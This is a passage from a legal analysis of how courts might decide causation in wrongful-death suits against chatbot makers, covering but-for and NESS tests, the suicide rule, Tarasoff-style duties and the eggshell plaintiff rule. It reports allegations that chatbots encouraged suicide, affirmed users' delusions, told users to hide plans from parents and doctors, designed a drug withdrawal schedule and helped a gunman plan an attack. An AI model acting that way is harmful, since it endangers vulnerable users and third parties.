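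Some claims do justify imagining no chatbot. If it was wrongful to let a 15-year-old use the product, as Mathias Habib's father suggests, the conversations would not have happened without that wrong. The same is true if the company should have held a model back until it had finished testing, or if a proper warning would have led a parent to keep a child off the app. Lawyers in cases like *Viner* draw a similar distinction between a "no deal" scenario, in which the client would have walked away, and a "better deal" scenario, in which the client would have obtained better terms.

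The safer chatbot is harder to specify because many designs are possible. A company will propose the smallest change that would have made its product lawful, such as a clearer referral to a crisis line, and then argue that the user would have ignored it. A family will propose something more drastic, such as an alert to a parent. A drastic measure is more likely to have saved the user, but it is harder to prove that the company was wrong to omit it. Suppose a jury finds a 0.8 chance that the law required a clearer referral and a 0.3 chance that the referral would have saved the user. For the parental alert, the jury's figures are 0.4 and 0.7. The family loses on both theories because each has one element that isn't proved on the balance of probabilities.

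Ending the conversation is the most specific of the three comparisons, and it suits a claim that the company should have stopped at a recognisable moment of danger. That claim is about an omission, and Fischer's *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases* warns that some omissions create "an intractable proof problem". It contrasts omissions with a spark that lands on a dry leaf, where hardly anyone would doubt what started the fire. An intervention that never happened leaves no evidence of what effect it would have had. A family's lawyers can reply that a chatbot that fails to stop is still sending messages, so the company acted as well as failing to act. That may help to establish a duty, but the jury must still decide what the user would have done if the conversation had ended.

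It also matters when the family says the system should have stopped. If it had stopped in the first weeks, the user could have started again the next day, and it is hard to argue that a company had to shut him out before he had written anything alarming. On the last night the danger was obvious, but he might already have made up his mind. The family's argument is strongest for the earliest moment at which a careful company would have stopped the system.

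### A model with numbers

A simple model shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a user comes to harm once his distress reaches 250 units. He has 180 units before he opens the app, other stress adds 20, and the chatbot adds 90, for a total of 290. Without the chatbot, the total would have been 200, which is below the threshold. The chatbot is therefore a but-for cause of the harm, even though his earlier distress was twice as large as the amount the chatbot added.

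If the wrong was a design defect, the jury has to consider what a safer chatbot would have done. If it would have added 30 units, he would have reached only 230, so the defect caused the harm. If it would have added 55, he would have reached 255, and the claim fails even though the defect made him worse. A safer chatbot might also have comforted him and lowered the total. The effect of ending the conversation depends on when it would have ended. Suppose the real chatbot had added 40 units by March and 70 by the start of the last night. Stopping in March would have left him at 240, but stopping on the last night would have been too late, because he was already at 270.

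The example so far assumes that nothing would have replaced the chatbot. Suppose instead that without it he would have spent his evenings on an internet forum, which would have added 60 units. He would then have reached 260, so the chatbot is no longer a but-for cause. A company making this argument needs evidence that he would have used the forum and that it would have affected him in that way, not just that such forums exist.

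In another version of the example, there is no forum, and the 20 units of other stress become 80, all from losing his job. The total is 350. Without the chatbot it would be 260, and without the job loss 270, both still enough to harm him. Neither was necessary, so neither is a but-for cause. Only the earlier distress is, because without it the total would be 170, which is too low to harm him. Yet the earlier distress was not enough to harm him by itself. The harm also required either the chatbot or the job loss, but neither counts as a cause under the but-for test.

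Legal theorists developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test for cases like this. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without it. The earlier distress and the chatbot total 270, which is enough, while the earlier distress alone is 180, which is not, so the chatbot is a cause. The job loss is also a cause, because it and the earlier distress total 260, which is also enough.

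| Version of the model | Actual total | Total without the chatbot | Chatbot a but-for cause? | Chatbot a NESS cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier distress 180, other stress 20 | 290 | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but a forum would have added 60 | 290 | 260 | No | Yes |
| Earlier distress 180, other stress 80 | 350 | 260 | No | Yes |
| Earlier distress 260, other stress 20 | 370 | 280 | No | Disputed |

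Section 27 of the Third Restatement gives the same answer as NESS when the other stress is 80, because the chatbot and the job loss would each have been a but-for cause if the other had been absent. In the Institute's illustration, three people lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain. Any two of them could have pushed it over, but none could have done it alone, and all three are causes. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* attributes this extension of causation to the NESS test and describes it in terms of a group of negligent injurers. In a chatbot case, the other causes in the set would mostly be misfortunes rather than negligent acts, so a family would also need *Anderson*'s rule that it makes no difference if the second cause is innocent.

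Not all courts go this far. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court treated sets of causes as an optional aid to thinking, and the instruction it approved for these rare cases refers to an act "fully capable of causing the plaintiff's harm". A chatbot that contributes 90 units toward a threshold of 250 is not fully capable of causing the harm by itself. California's definition of independent causes in *Viner* also requires each force to have been sufficient on its own.

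A California appeal court widened that definition in 2017, in a case about a smoker who died of lung cancer. The exception also applies to more than two causes, "partial combinations of which are sufficient to cause the harm", according to the passage that the Judicial Council of California quotes. If a judge followed that ruling in a chatbot case, the jury would not hear the optional but-for sentence and would only have to decide whether the chatbot had contributed more than trivially. That omission could decide the trial for a family in the situation described in the third row. But the appeal court was worried that three equally guilty cigarette makers could each escape liability by blaming the other two. That concern does not apply when the other causes are an illness and a lost job, so OpenAI would have grounds to ask a judge to confine the ruling to cases with several wrongdoers.

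The forum in the second row poses a different problem because it never did anything to the user. Under NESS only real conditions count, so a hypothetical forum cannot displace the chatbot as a cause. Under the but-for test it can, unless the forum would have acted more slowly and the user would have lived longer. Californian judges have disagreed about a similar argument in smoking cases. In 2004 an appeal court rejected a claim over high-nicotine cigarettes because nobody had shown that the smoker would have smoked less if the maker had reduced the nicotine. The court in the 2017 case thought this was a mistake, and that a smoker's willingness to smoke other dangerous cigarettes was a matter of shared fault, not causation. If judges extended that view to chatbots, a company would gain less from arguing that the user would have found another chatbot just as bad.

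The last row is the best version of the facts for OpenAI, because the illness alone was enough to cause the harm. The chatbot is plainly not a but-for cause in that row. It also doesn't complete a sufficient set, as long as the illness counts as one indivisible condition. Some supporters of NESS would split the illness into parts, so that 160 units of it and the chatbot's 90 just reach the threshold. That makes almost any contribution a cause, and the trivial ones would then have to be excluded under section 36. It also seems to fit poorly with the ordinary idea of causation, since the user would have suffered the same harm at the same time without the chatbot.

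### Why distress may not add up

In the model, each influence has its own size, and the sizes can be added. That is roughly true of some poisons, but there are good reasons to doubt it here.

One is that the influences affect each other. Suppose that only half of the 80 units of other stress came from the job loss and the rest came from quarrels with the user's family, which he would not have had without the chatbot's encouragement. Removing the chatbot now removes 130 units instead of 90 and leaves him at 220, so the chatbot is a but-for cause after all. The American Law Institute recognises in its comments on section 26 that the other causes of a harm may themselves be "influenced by the tortious conduct". A defence expert who lists a user's quarrels and isolation as alternative explanations therefore needs to show that they began without the chatbot.

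A message may also distress someone more if he is already in despair. For example, a conversation that raises distress by 45 percent would take him from 200 units to 290, but a happier user only from 40 to 58. The chatbot and the illness would together have produced his 90-unit increase, so an expert who gave each a percentage share would be inventing the figures. The but-for test still works, since it requires only his total distress with the wrong and without it.

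Other replies may cause harm without adding distress. When ChatGPT allegedly advised Adam Raine not to confide in his mother, he might even have felt better for a while. The harm, if there was any, was that he lost a person who could have stepped in. Adding up the pressures on someone leaves out this kind of harm. It also assumes a fixed threshold, but the threshold must move if a person can go in and out of mortal danger overnight.

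Nobody can measure these quantities. California courts accept that causation is "incapable of mathematical proof" and let jurors draw on ordinary experience, but they require an expert when the issue is too complex for that. The model is still a useful check on expert testimony. A psychiatrist who testifies only that the chatbot "contributed" to a death gives an opinion consistent with every row of the table. To satisfy the but-for test, the psychiatrist has to say what condition the user would have been in without the company's wrong, and why.

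### A suit with a measurable link

In one recent suit, part of the alleged path from chatbot to death can be measured. On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court has tested the allegations.

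EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) sets out the complaint in more detail. Wan was taking 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day and worried that it affected her speech. Amazon had told her it was eliminating her role, and she wanted to speak more fluently in job interviews. The plan, which began on 16 January, would have brought her dose to zero in about 25 days. ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about it at an appointment on 29 January. She declined a test of the drug level in her blood at that appointment. She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her parents' lawyers report a lamotrigine level of 0.64 micrograms per millilitre after death, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14.

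The blood test is evidence that Wan had reduced the drug, and the dates match the taper schedule. Her parents also have some evidence of general causation, because the drug's official American label warns that stopping it abruptly may make seizures more frequent. But people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine, so the low blood level makes the taper a more likely cause but doesn't prove that it was one.

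The choice of comparison matters as much here as in the suicide cases. According to the label, patients should taper off the drug over at least two weeks, and the chatbot's plan allowed 25 days. If the wrong was that the schedule was too fast, OpenAI can answer that a doctor might have approved a similar one and that she could have died anyway. Her parents would do better to argue that the chatbot should not have planned the withdrawal at all. A jury would then ask what her doctor would have done, and the doctor might have kept her on the drug, replaced it or watched her closely. If the wrong was the advice to keep quiet, the comparison starts at the appointment on 29 January, when a doctor who knew about the taper would have had about two weeks to reverse it.

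OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Neither statement addresses causation. A stronger defense would be that she had her own reasons for stopping the drug and might have stopped without a chatbot. Her parents must prove otherwise, but they need to reconstruct only one practical decision, and the appointment shows that she was still seeing a doctor while she was making it.

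## Whether the user's own act breaks the chain

In the suicide cases, the user carried out the final act. A family can pass the but-for test and still lose if that act was a superseding cause. A superseding cause defense concerns the scope of liability, not factual cause, and a judge may accept it before a jury hears any evidence about the chatbot.

An act is not a superseding cause merely because it came last or was voluntary. In the Third Restatement, the American Law Institute tried to replace the label "superseding cause" with a question about risk. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. Section 34 applies the same limit when an independent act or a force of nature also contributed. The usual example is a hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child. He is liable if she fires it and wounds somebody, because that danger is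 why he should not have given it to her, but not if she drops it and breaks a toe, because the risk of dropping it is not what made his conduct wrongful.

A court using this approach would ask what made the chatbot's design wrongful. If the design was wrongful because it encouraged suicidal users to die, then suicide is the harm the company should have guarded against, and the user's choice does not take it outside the scope of liability. A company would benefit from a narrower description of the risk, for instance that a flattering chatbot risks only loneliness and wasted time. A family might prefer a broad description, such as psychological harm, but a judge could object that it would cover almost any injury to a user.

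California judges still use the term "superseding cause" and treat it as a defence that the defendant must prove. If a third party commits a crime, the state's model jury instruction requires the defendant to show that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit that type of act. But for a person's own suicide, California has an older rule that is less favourable to families.

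### The suicide rule and its exceptions

Traditionally, courts treat suicide as a superseding cause as a matter of law, so a judge can dismiss the claim without a trial. *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis* (2025), a post on a torts blog, says this is still the prevailing approach in the United States, though more courts are abandoning it.

Whitener (2026), in *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc*, recounts an early example from Washington State. A taxi badly injured Harvey Arsnow, who died by suicide after the trial of his injury claim ended without a verdict. In 1930 the state's Supreme Court rejected his widow's claim because she could not show that he had acted in delirium or frenzy, or on an uncontrollable impulse that his injuries had produced.

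The leading California decision, *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), makes similar exceptions. A widow alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated her husband until he died by suicide. The appeal court said a merely negligent defendant is liable only if the negligence caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse to die. If the person understood the act and could have stopped himself, a negligent defendant is not liable. But if the defendant intended to cause serious distress, it is enough that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, whatever the person's state of mind.

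In *Fuller v. Preis* (1974), New York's highest court held that an irresistible impulse to die by suicide can develop over time. A surgeon began having seizures after a car accident and died by suicide seven months later. The defence pointed to other troubles in his life, including illness in his family, but the court held that a jury could still find that the driver's negligence caused his death.

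A family suing in England would have to prove less about the user's loss of control than one suing in California. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory machine severed most of Thomas Corr's right ear, and he became severely depressed and died by suicide almost six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable. Corr was legally sane and knew what he was doing, but depression had impaired his ability to choose, so his suicide was not a free and informed decision that would break the chain of causation. However, both sides in *Corr* accepted that the accident had caused the depression, whereas a chatbot company would dispute that its chatbot had caused the user's.

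Courts make another exception for defendants with a duty to prevent suicide, such as a hospital treating a patient it knows to be at risk. The Supreme Court of California interpreted this duty narrowly in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, 24, had received counselling from pastors at his church, who knew that he had recently attempted suicide. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty, even if they can foresee the danger.

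Two states have recently moved away from the traditional rule. In Nevada, a trial judge had ruled for a doctor because the patient was not in his custody, according to the opinion on FindLaw. In June 2025, the state's Supreme Court held that suicide is not a complete defence to a malpractice claim (summarised in Bergquist, 2025, *Bourne vs. Valdes, M.D*).

The Washington case concerned four people aged 17 to 27 who died after taking a toxic chemical they had bought from Amazon. Their families alleged that Amazon had known for years that people were buying it for suicide, but kept selling it and recommended related products alongside it. An appeals court dismissed the claims, but the state's Supreme Court reinstated them in February 2026. Whitener wrote that whether suicide was a foreseeable consequence of the sales was a question for the jury.

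Another post on the torts blog, *Washington Court allows claim against Amazon based on plaintiffs' decedent's suicide* (2026), slightly overstates the ruling by saying that the court rejected the suicide rule. The main opinion held that the 1930 decision "does not control here" because Amazon allegedly knew of the risk before it acted. Justice Mungia, concurring, would have overturned the rule, reasoning that people who die by suicide act under duress from overwhelming pain and so do not choose voluntarily in the legal sense.

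The families in the coordinated ChatGPT cases can cite this decision as persuasive authority, though it does not bind California judges. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, argued in *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* that Amazon's customer data helped it predict how customers would use its products. A chatbot company may have much better evidence of suicide risk, since some users describe their plans in their messages.

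### Which exception months of dialogue might fit

Suits alleging psychosis fit California's exception for mental illness best. One is *Gavalas v. Google*, which Joel Gavalas filed in federal court in San Jose in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, who was 36. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), Jonathan began using the Gemini chatbot for ordinary purposes such as help with writing. The suit alleges that within two months he was scouting a possible violent mission, and that a four-day descent ended in "coached suicide". The chatbot allegedly encouraged him to die so that they could be together.

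If he believed that, a psychiatrist could testify that he had lost the ability to control his actions. The family must also prove that Gemini caused the illness. Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reported Google's claim that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role-play, which suggests that Jonathan knew they were fiction. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reported that Google also said the chatbot repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. No ruling on causation in the case was known as of early December 2026.

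The exception fits *Raine* less well. Adam planned for weeks, and OpenAI can argue that this shows self-control. His parents can answer with *Fuller*, where the impulse developed over months. His wish to leave something in his room so that someone would stop him could support either side, because it might show that he could still imagine living or that he no longer trusted himself to stop. *Tate* also requires the defendant's negligence to have caused the mental illness. His parents may struggle to show this because Adam had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT.

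Mathias Habib's family alleges that philosophical conversations with a chatbot persuaded him that death was freedom. Under *Tate*, OpenAI could argue that he understood his act and chose it for reasons. A company would then have a better defence if its chatbot calmly talked a user into suicide than if it drove him into psychosis, which is hard to justify. A court might avoid that result by treating a 15-year-old's choice as less free than an adult's.

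The exception for intentional wrongs would help families more, since they would not have to prove an uncontrollable impulse. But they would have to show that the company meant to cause serious distress, and wanting to keep users talking is not enough. A reply that looks cruel does not show this intent, since nobody at the company chose the words. Judge Conway dismissed a claim of this kind in *Garcia*.

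Whether a company had a duty to prevent suicide may depend on how the court describes its conduct. *Nally* concerned people who allegedly failed to help, so OpenAI will want to present itself as another bystander. The families will reply that ChatGPT made matters worse, and that a manufacturer must avoid selling a dangerous product whether or not it has a special relationship with the buyer. Both sides can cite the same conversations, in which ChatGPT advised Adam not to confide in his mother (an act) and did not alert his parents (an omission).

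*Tate* states rules for negligence and intentional wrongs, but not for strict product liability. OpenAI can argue that a defendant who was not careless should receive at least as much protection as a negligent one. The families can argue that a manufacturer should be liable for any use it could foresee, including a suicidal one.

A user's knowledge of the danger can also defeat a claim based on a missing warning. The law firm Dechert (2024) describes *McCarthy*, a federal case over the same chemical as the Washington suit. The court found that a missing warning could not have caused the deaths, because the buyers had chosen the product for its known dangers. A chatbot user is in a different position if the hidden danger is the chatbot's effect on his judgement. He may know exactly how dangerous a method is but not how months of agreement from a chatbot might affect him.

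### A song, a counsellor or a person urging the act

In *Garcia*, Character.AI compared the case to a 1980s suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. A California appeal court had rejected such a suit in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), over a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Osbourne's records for hours. The court held that the First Amendment protected the songs and that the death was not a foreseeable enough result of them to create liability.

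Part of the reasoning in *McCollum* helps the chatbot families. Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier and had no "dynamic interaction" with particular listeners. The court contrasted this with *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station's live contest had teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. One of them forced another motorist off the road and killed him, and the Supreme Court of California held the station liable. A chatbot resembles the contest more than the record because it interacts with a particular person and adapts its replies to him. But a chatbot can interact with someone without urging him to act, and one that discusses the meaning of life with a sad teenager has not necessarily encouraged anything dangerous.

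A chatbot that a user confides in for months looks more like the pastors in *Nally*. That comparison favours OpenAI, because the pastors knew Nally personally and the court still found no duty to refer him elsewhere. But the court was also reluctant to discourage private and religious counselling, a concern that applies less to a company selling subscriptions. Miers and Yeh warn, however, that fear of liability could make companies end conversations that users need.

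The comparison with a person who urges suicide comes from *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts criminal case. Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, died by suicide in July 2014. She had encouraged him by text message, and when he stopped partway through the attempt, she told him by phone to continue. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. The court accepted that words alone could overcome a vulnerable person's will, so Carter had caused Roy's death even though the final act was his.

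*Carter* does not create civil liability, and Carter was an individual who knew what was happening, while nobody at OpenAI was reading Adam's messages on his last night. But the prosecution had to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, a much stricter standard than a civil claimant faces. The judge also distinguished the texts from the call, finding that Roy broke the chain that began with his own plan when he stopped, and that only Carter's instruction to continue caused his death. A defence lawyer could use that reasoning against a claim based on months of dialogue, especially if the user had abandoned an earlier attempt.

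The conversations immediately before a death, as alleged in *Shamblin* and *Gavalas*, most closely resemble Carter's telephone call. Even in those cases, the families will have to distinguish encouragement from a failure to object. Zane Shamblin's chatbot allegedly wrote that it was not there to stop him, which is weaker than telling him to continue. The conversations in earlier months usually look more like bad counselling, and *Nally* gives little support to a claim on that basis.

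### When the user kills someone else

On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. First County Bank is suing OpenAI in state court on behalf of Adams's estate. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, is suing in federal court. According to the complaints, Soelberg had spent hundreds of hours over several months talking with GPT-4o, which reinforced his belief that people close to him were watching him and trying to kill him.

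The bank does not have to overcome the suicide rule, because Adams did not choose to die. Under California's instruction on third-party crimes, OpenAI would have to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen this type of act. If a chatbot tells a paranoid man that his mother is trying to kill him, violence against her is easier to foresee than most crimes. But OpenAI can reply that very few deluded people kill anyone, and that it could not have predicted a killing when it designed the product.

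OpenAI might cite *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), in which a driver using Apple's FaceTime video app hit another car and killed a child. The child's family argued that Apple should have made the app unusable while driving. A California appeal court held that Apple owed no duty and that its design was not a proximate cause, partly because the driver's own conduct came between the design and the crash. The bank can distinguish the case because ChatGPT allegedly gave Soelberg his reason for violence, whereas FaceTime did not persuade the driver to drive badly.

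Lyons has a harder claim, though she can use the exception for mental illness. Courthouse News quotes her allegation that the deaths would not have happened "but for" Soelberg's relationship with ChatGPT, but she also alleges that ChatGPT expanded a delusional world he was "more than ready to believe". The second allegation raises the question of whether he would have become as ill without ChatGPT. A belief that his mother was trying to kill him may also explain why he killed her better than it explains why he killed himself. If he killed himself out of horror at what he had done, the causal chain runs through his own crime, and OpenAI would have another reason to argue that the chain ended there.

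In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit while the bank's went ahead. Lyons had argued in March that the two suits were distinct, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. Seeborg reasoned that a chatbot might have caused Adams's death by encouraging violence against others without having caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm. He also noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew about, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

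He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death, or whether Soelberg's acts were superseding causes. But his distinction fits the Third Restatement's approach, which requires a court to compare each death with the risk that made the design wrongful. OpenAI could therefore lose one suit and win the other on the same chat log. As of early December, no ruling on causation in either suit was known.

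The suits over the Florida State University shooting are more about information and planning. Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two people killed in the April 2025 attack. She sued OpenAI in May 2026, after state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had answered the gunman's questions about timing, location and weapons, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. In August a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued the company and more than a dozen affiliates (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

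OpenAI could argue that the gunman would have found the same information elsewhere and attacked anyway, but that would not necessarily defeat Joshi's claim. Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* reports that Chabba worked for a food services company and was on campus for meetings. If ChatGPT's answers affected when and where the gunman attacked, Chabba might have lived without them, even though others would have died. Joshi would need evidence that the gunman relied on those answers, such as a change of plan soon after he received them.

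Her claims include negligent entrustment, the wrong of giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as car keys to a drunk driver. This theory makes superseding cause harder to argue, because the recipient's misuse is what makes the handover wrongful. But the supplier must have known, or had reason to know, that this particular person was dangerous. In its September motion to dismiss, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

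According to CyberScoop, Joshi's complaint alleges that the user's many conversations "cumulatively" revealed the danger and that ChatGPT could recall earlier ones. The argument has some force, because a question that looks innocent alone may look alarming after hundreds of others. But a system can retrieve old messages without assessing them together, and perhaps no person read them. In October, a widow suing over the shooting also argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on the motion was known as of early December.

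Florida's own suit accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. A defendant who knowingly helps with a killing cannot call the killing a superseding cause. But the state would have to show much more knowledge than negligence requires, and an automatic reply is weak evidence that anybody at the company knew. A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in September, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

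### What a warning would have changed

Joshi's argument that OpenAI should have recognised the danger resembles the reasoning in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable victim once they know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) proposes a narrow version of this duty for AI companies.

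A duty of this kind defeats the superseding cause argument, because a company that must protect people from a user's violence cannot escape liability by blaming that violence. But the claimant must still prove factual cause by showing that a warning would have prevented the killing. In *Tarasoff*, the doctors notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff. A warning to Tarasoff herself might have saved her, even if a second warning to the police would not have.

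The uncertainty grows with each step. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that a company's report would have reached a police officer, a 0.6 chance that the officer would then have acted, and a 0.5 chance that this would have prevented the attack. The chance that the report would have saved the victim is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, well short of the balance of probabilities, even though each step alone was at least as likely as not. A claimant can raise that chance by showing that the company should have taken several measures, such as reporting the user and closing his account.

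The lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, involve both parts of the problem. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had suspended her account in June 2025 and discussed whether to tell the police, but decided that her messages did not meet its threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Victims and their families sued, and in September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

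Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a motion whose text became public on 7 December, denies having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". The company counts over 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and over 500 suggestions that the user seek professional help. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), OpenAI also says that after several safety responses in the autumn, the user wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

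The fall in use helps OpenAI argue that ChatGPT did not cause the attack. It helps much less against the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police, because a report in June would have given them about eight months to act, whatever she used later. Her continued use of ChatGPT after the suspension suggests that closing an account alone may achieve little. The families will have to show what the police would probably have done with a report.

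Lior acknowledges that violence is hard to predict and that a duty to warn could produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a company's 100 million users will attack somebody, and that its software detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. That is about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1 percent of its reports would concern a real attacker. She also warns that a broad duty could encourage surveillance, or tempt companies to stop monitoring so that they know less. Her narrow duty would apply mainly to conversations that a company's systems had already flagged.

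*Gavalas* might meet that condition. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged Jonathan Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and Google never restricted it. Lior suggests that a company could limit a user's access or alert an emergency contact the user chose in advance. An emergency contact would make causation easier to examine, because that person could testify about what they would have done after an alert.

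A case closer to *Tarasoff* began in San Francisco in April 2026. A woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her, and a judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The potential victim was known by name, which is rare in these cases. If OpenAI restored such an account and the user then attacked her, the company could hardly argue that the attack was unforeseeable. She would still have to prove that keeping him off ChatGPT would have prevented the attack.

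### What California's AB 316 rules out

A company might also argue that the chatbot's reply broke the chain because it was an independent event between the company's design choices and the harm, like a third party's crime. Nobody at OpenAI told ChatGPT to advise Adam against confiding in his mother, and that advice seems to have violated the company's rules.

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. OpenAI can therefore still argue that Adam would have died anyway or that his own act was a superseding cause.

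An argument about foreseeability may be hard to distinguish from the autonomy defence. Suppose an engineer testifies that a dangerous reply was so rare that no reasonable test would have found it. The company would present this as evidence about foreseeability, and the family would object that it is the autonomy defence under another name. The law does not make a company liable for everything its system writes.

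OpenAI could argue that the law does not apply to deaths before it took effect, since California courts generally presume that new statutes are not retroactive. Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin and Suzanne Adams died in 2025. Their families could reply that the law only limits what a defendant may argue at trial, and that none of their trials had begun when it took effect. Bowen Wan and Mathias Habib died in 2026, so their families should not face this dispute.

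## Earlier vulnerability and the division of fault

AB 316 still allows a company to argue that other people were at fault, or that the user would have come to harm anyway. Both arguments usually start from the user's history. Adam Raine, for example, had thought about suicide for years, and a doctor had prescribed antidepressants for Zane Shamblin. Tort law makes a defendant pay in full for harm it causes to a fragile person. This rule only determines how much the defendant pays, so claimants must still prove that the defendant caused harm.

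### The eggshell plaintiff rule

The eggshell plaintiff rule is named for a textbook victim with a skull as thin as an eggshell. A blow that would only bruise most people fractures his skull, and whoever wrongly struck him must pay for the fracture. Section 31 of the Third Restatement applies the rule to mental as well as physical conditions, so a person with bipolar disorder can rely on it.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (2025) states the rule for jurors, who must award full compensation for the harm that the defendant's wrongful conduct caused, "even if a normally healthy person would not have suffered similar injury". Bentley (2017), advising other claimants' lawyers, called it "the homerun instruction".

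A chatbot company cannot reduce an award by proving that its replies would not have harmed most users. The claimant does not have to show that the company knew about the illness. What the company knew matters earlier, when the jury decides whether it was careless, because a reply that is harmless to most people may be dangerous to someone who has disclosed a history of mania.

But the instruction covers only harm that the claimant has first proved the defendant caused. Defendants can accept blame for an accident and still deny that it caused the claimant's injuries, as they did in a case before the California Courts of Appeal (1967). A claimant's earlier vulnerability explains how a minor act could have caused a serious injury, but it is not evidence that the act occurred.

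Vulnerability can make causation harder to prove. Suppose that over three months, 50 of every 1,000 people with bipolar disorder have a manic episode without using a chatbot, and 100 of every 1,000 do if they use a defective one. Among people without the disorder, the figures are 1 and 4. The chatbot is much more dangerous to the first group, because it adds 50 episodes per 1,000 people rather than 3. But if it never prevents an episode, the chance that it caused any one user's episode is 50 percent in the first group and 75 percent in the second. On those figures alone, the claimant with bipolar disorder just fails to meet the balance of probabilities, while the claimant without it succeeds.

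Expert evidence can also help both sides. In a case before the Supreme Court of California, a Mrs Taylor had suffered, both before and after an accident, from what doctors then called hysteria. A medical witness explained that any stress could bring it back or make it worse. A claimant could use similar testimony to show that a chatbot could set off an episode, and the company could use it to blame the episode on a quarrel or a lost job.

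The rule may also be less helpful to a user who suffered only emotional distress. In California, a claim for emotional distress alone requires distress so serious that an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with it. A company could argue that an unusually sensitive user fails that test. This argument is weaker if a suicide attempt left physical injuries.

### An illness that had already begun

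In July 2026 Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he left university after a brain injury in 2013 and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024. That autumn he told ChatGPT about the diagnosis and his medication. On 10 February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, which had to divert. On 1 March he told ChatGPT he believed he was Jesus Christ, but worried that he was "just in a crazy delusion". It replied that doubt was part of the journey. He attempted suicide at the end of the month, after ChatGPT told him that his absence would "shift nothing but the surface". He then spent almost two weeks in hospital.

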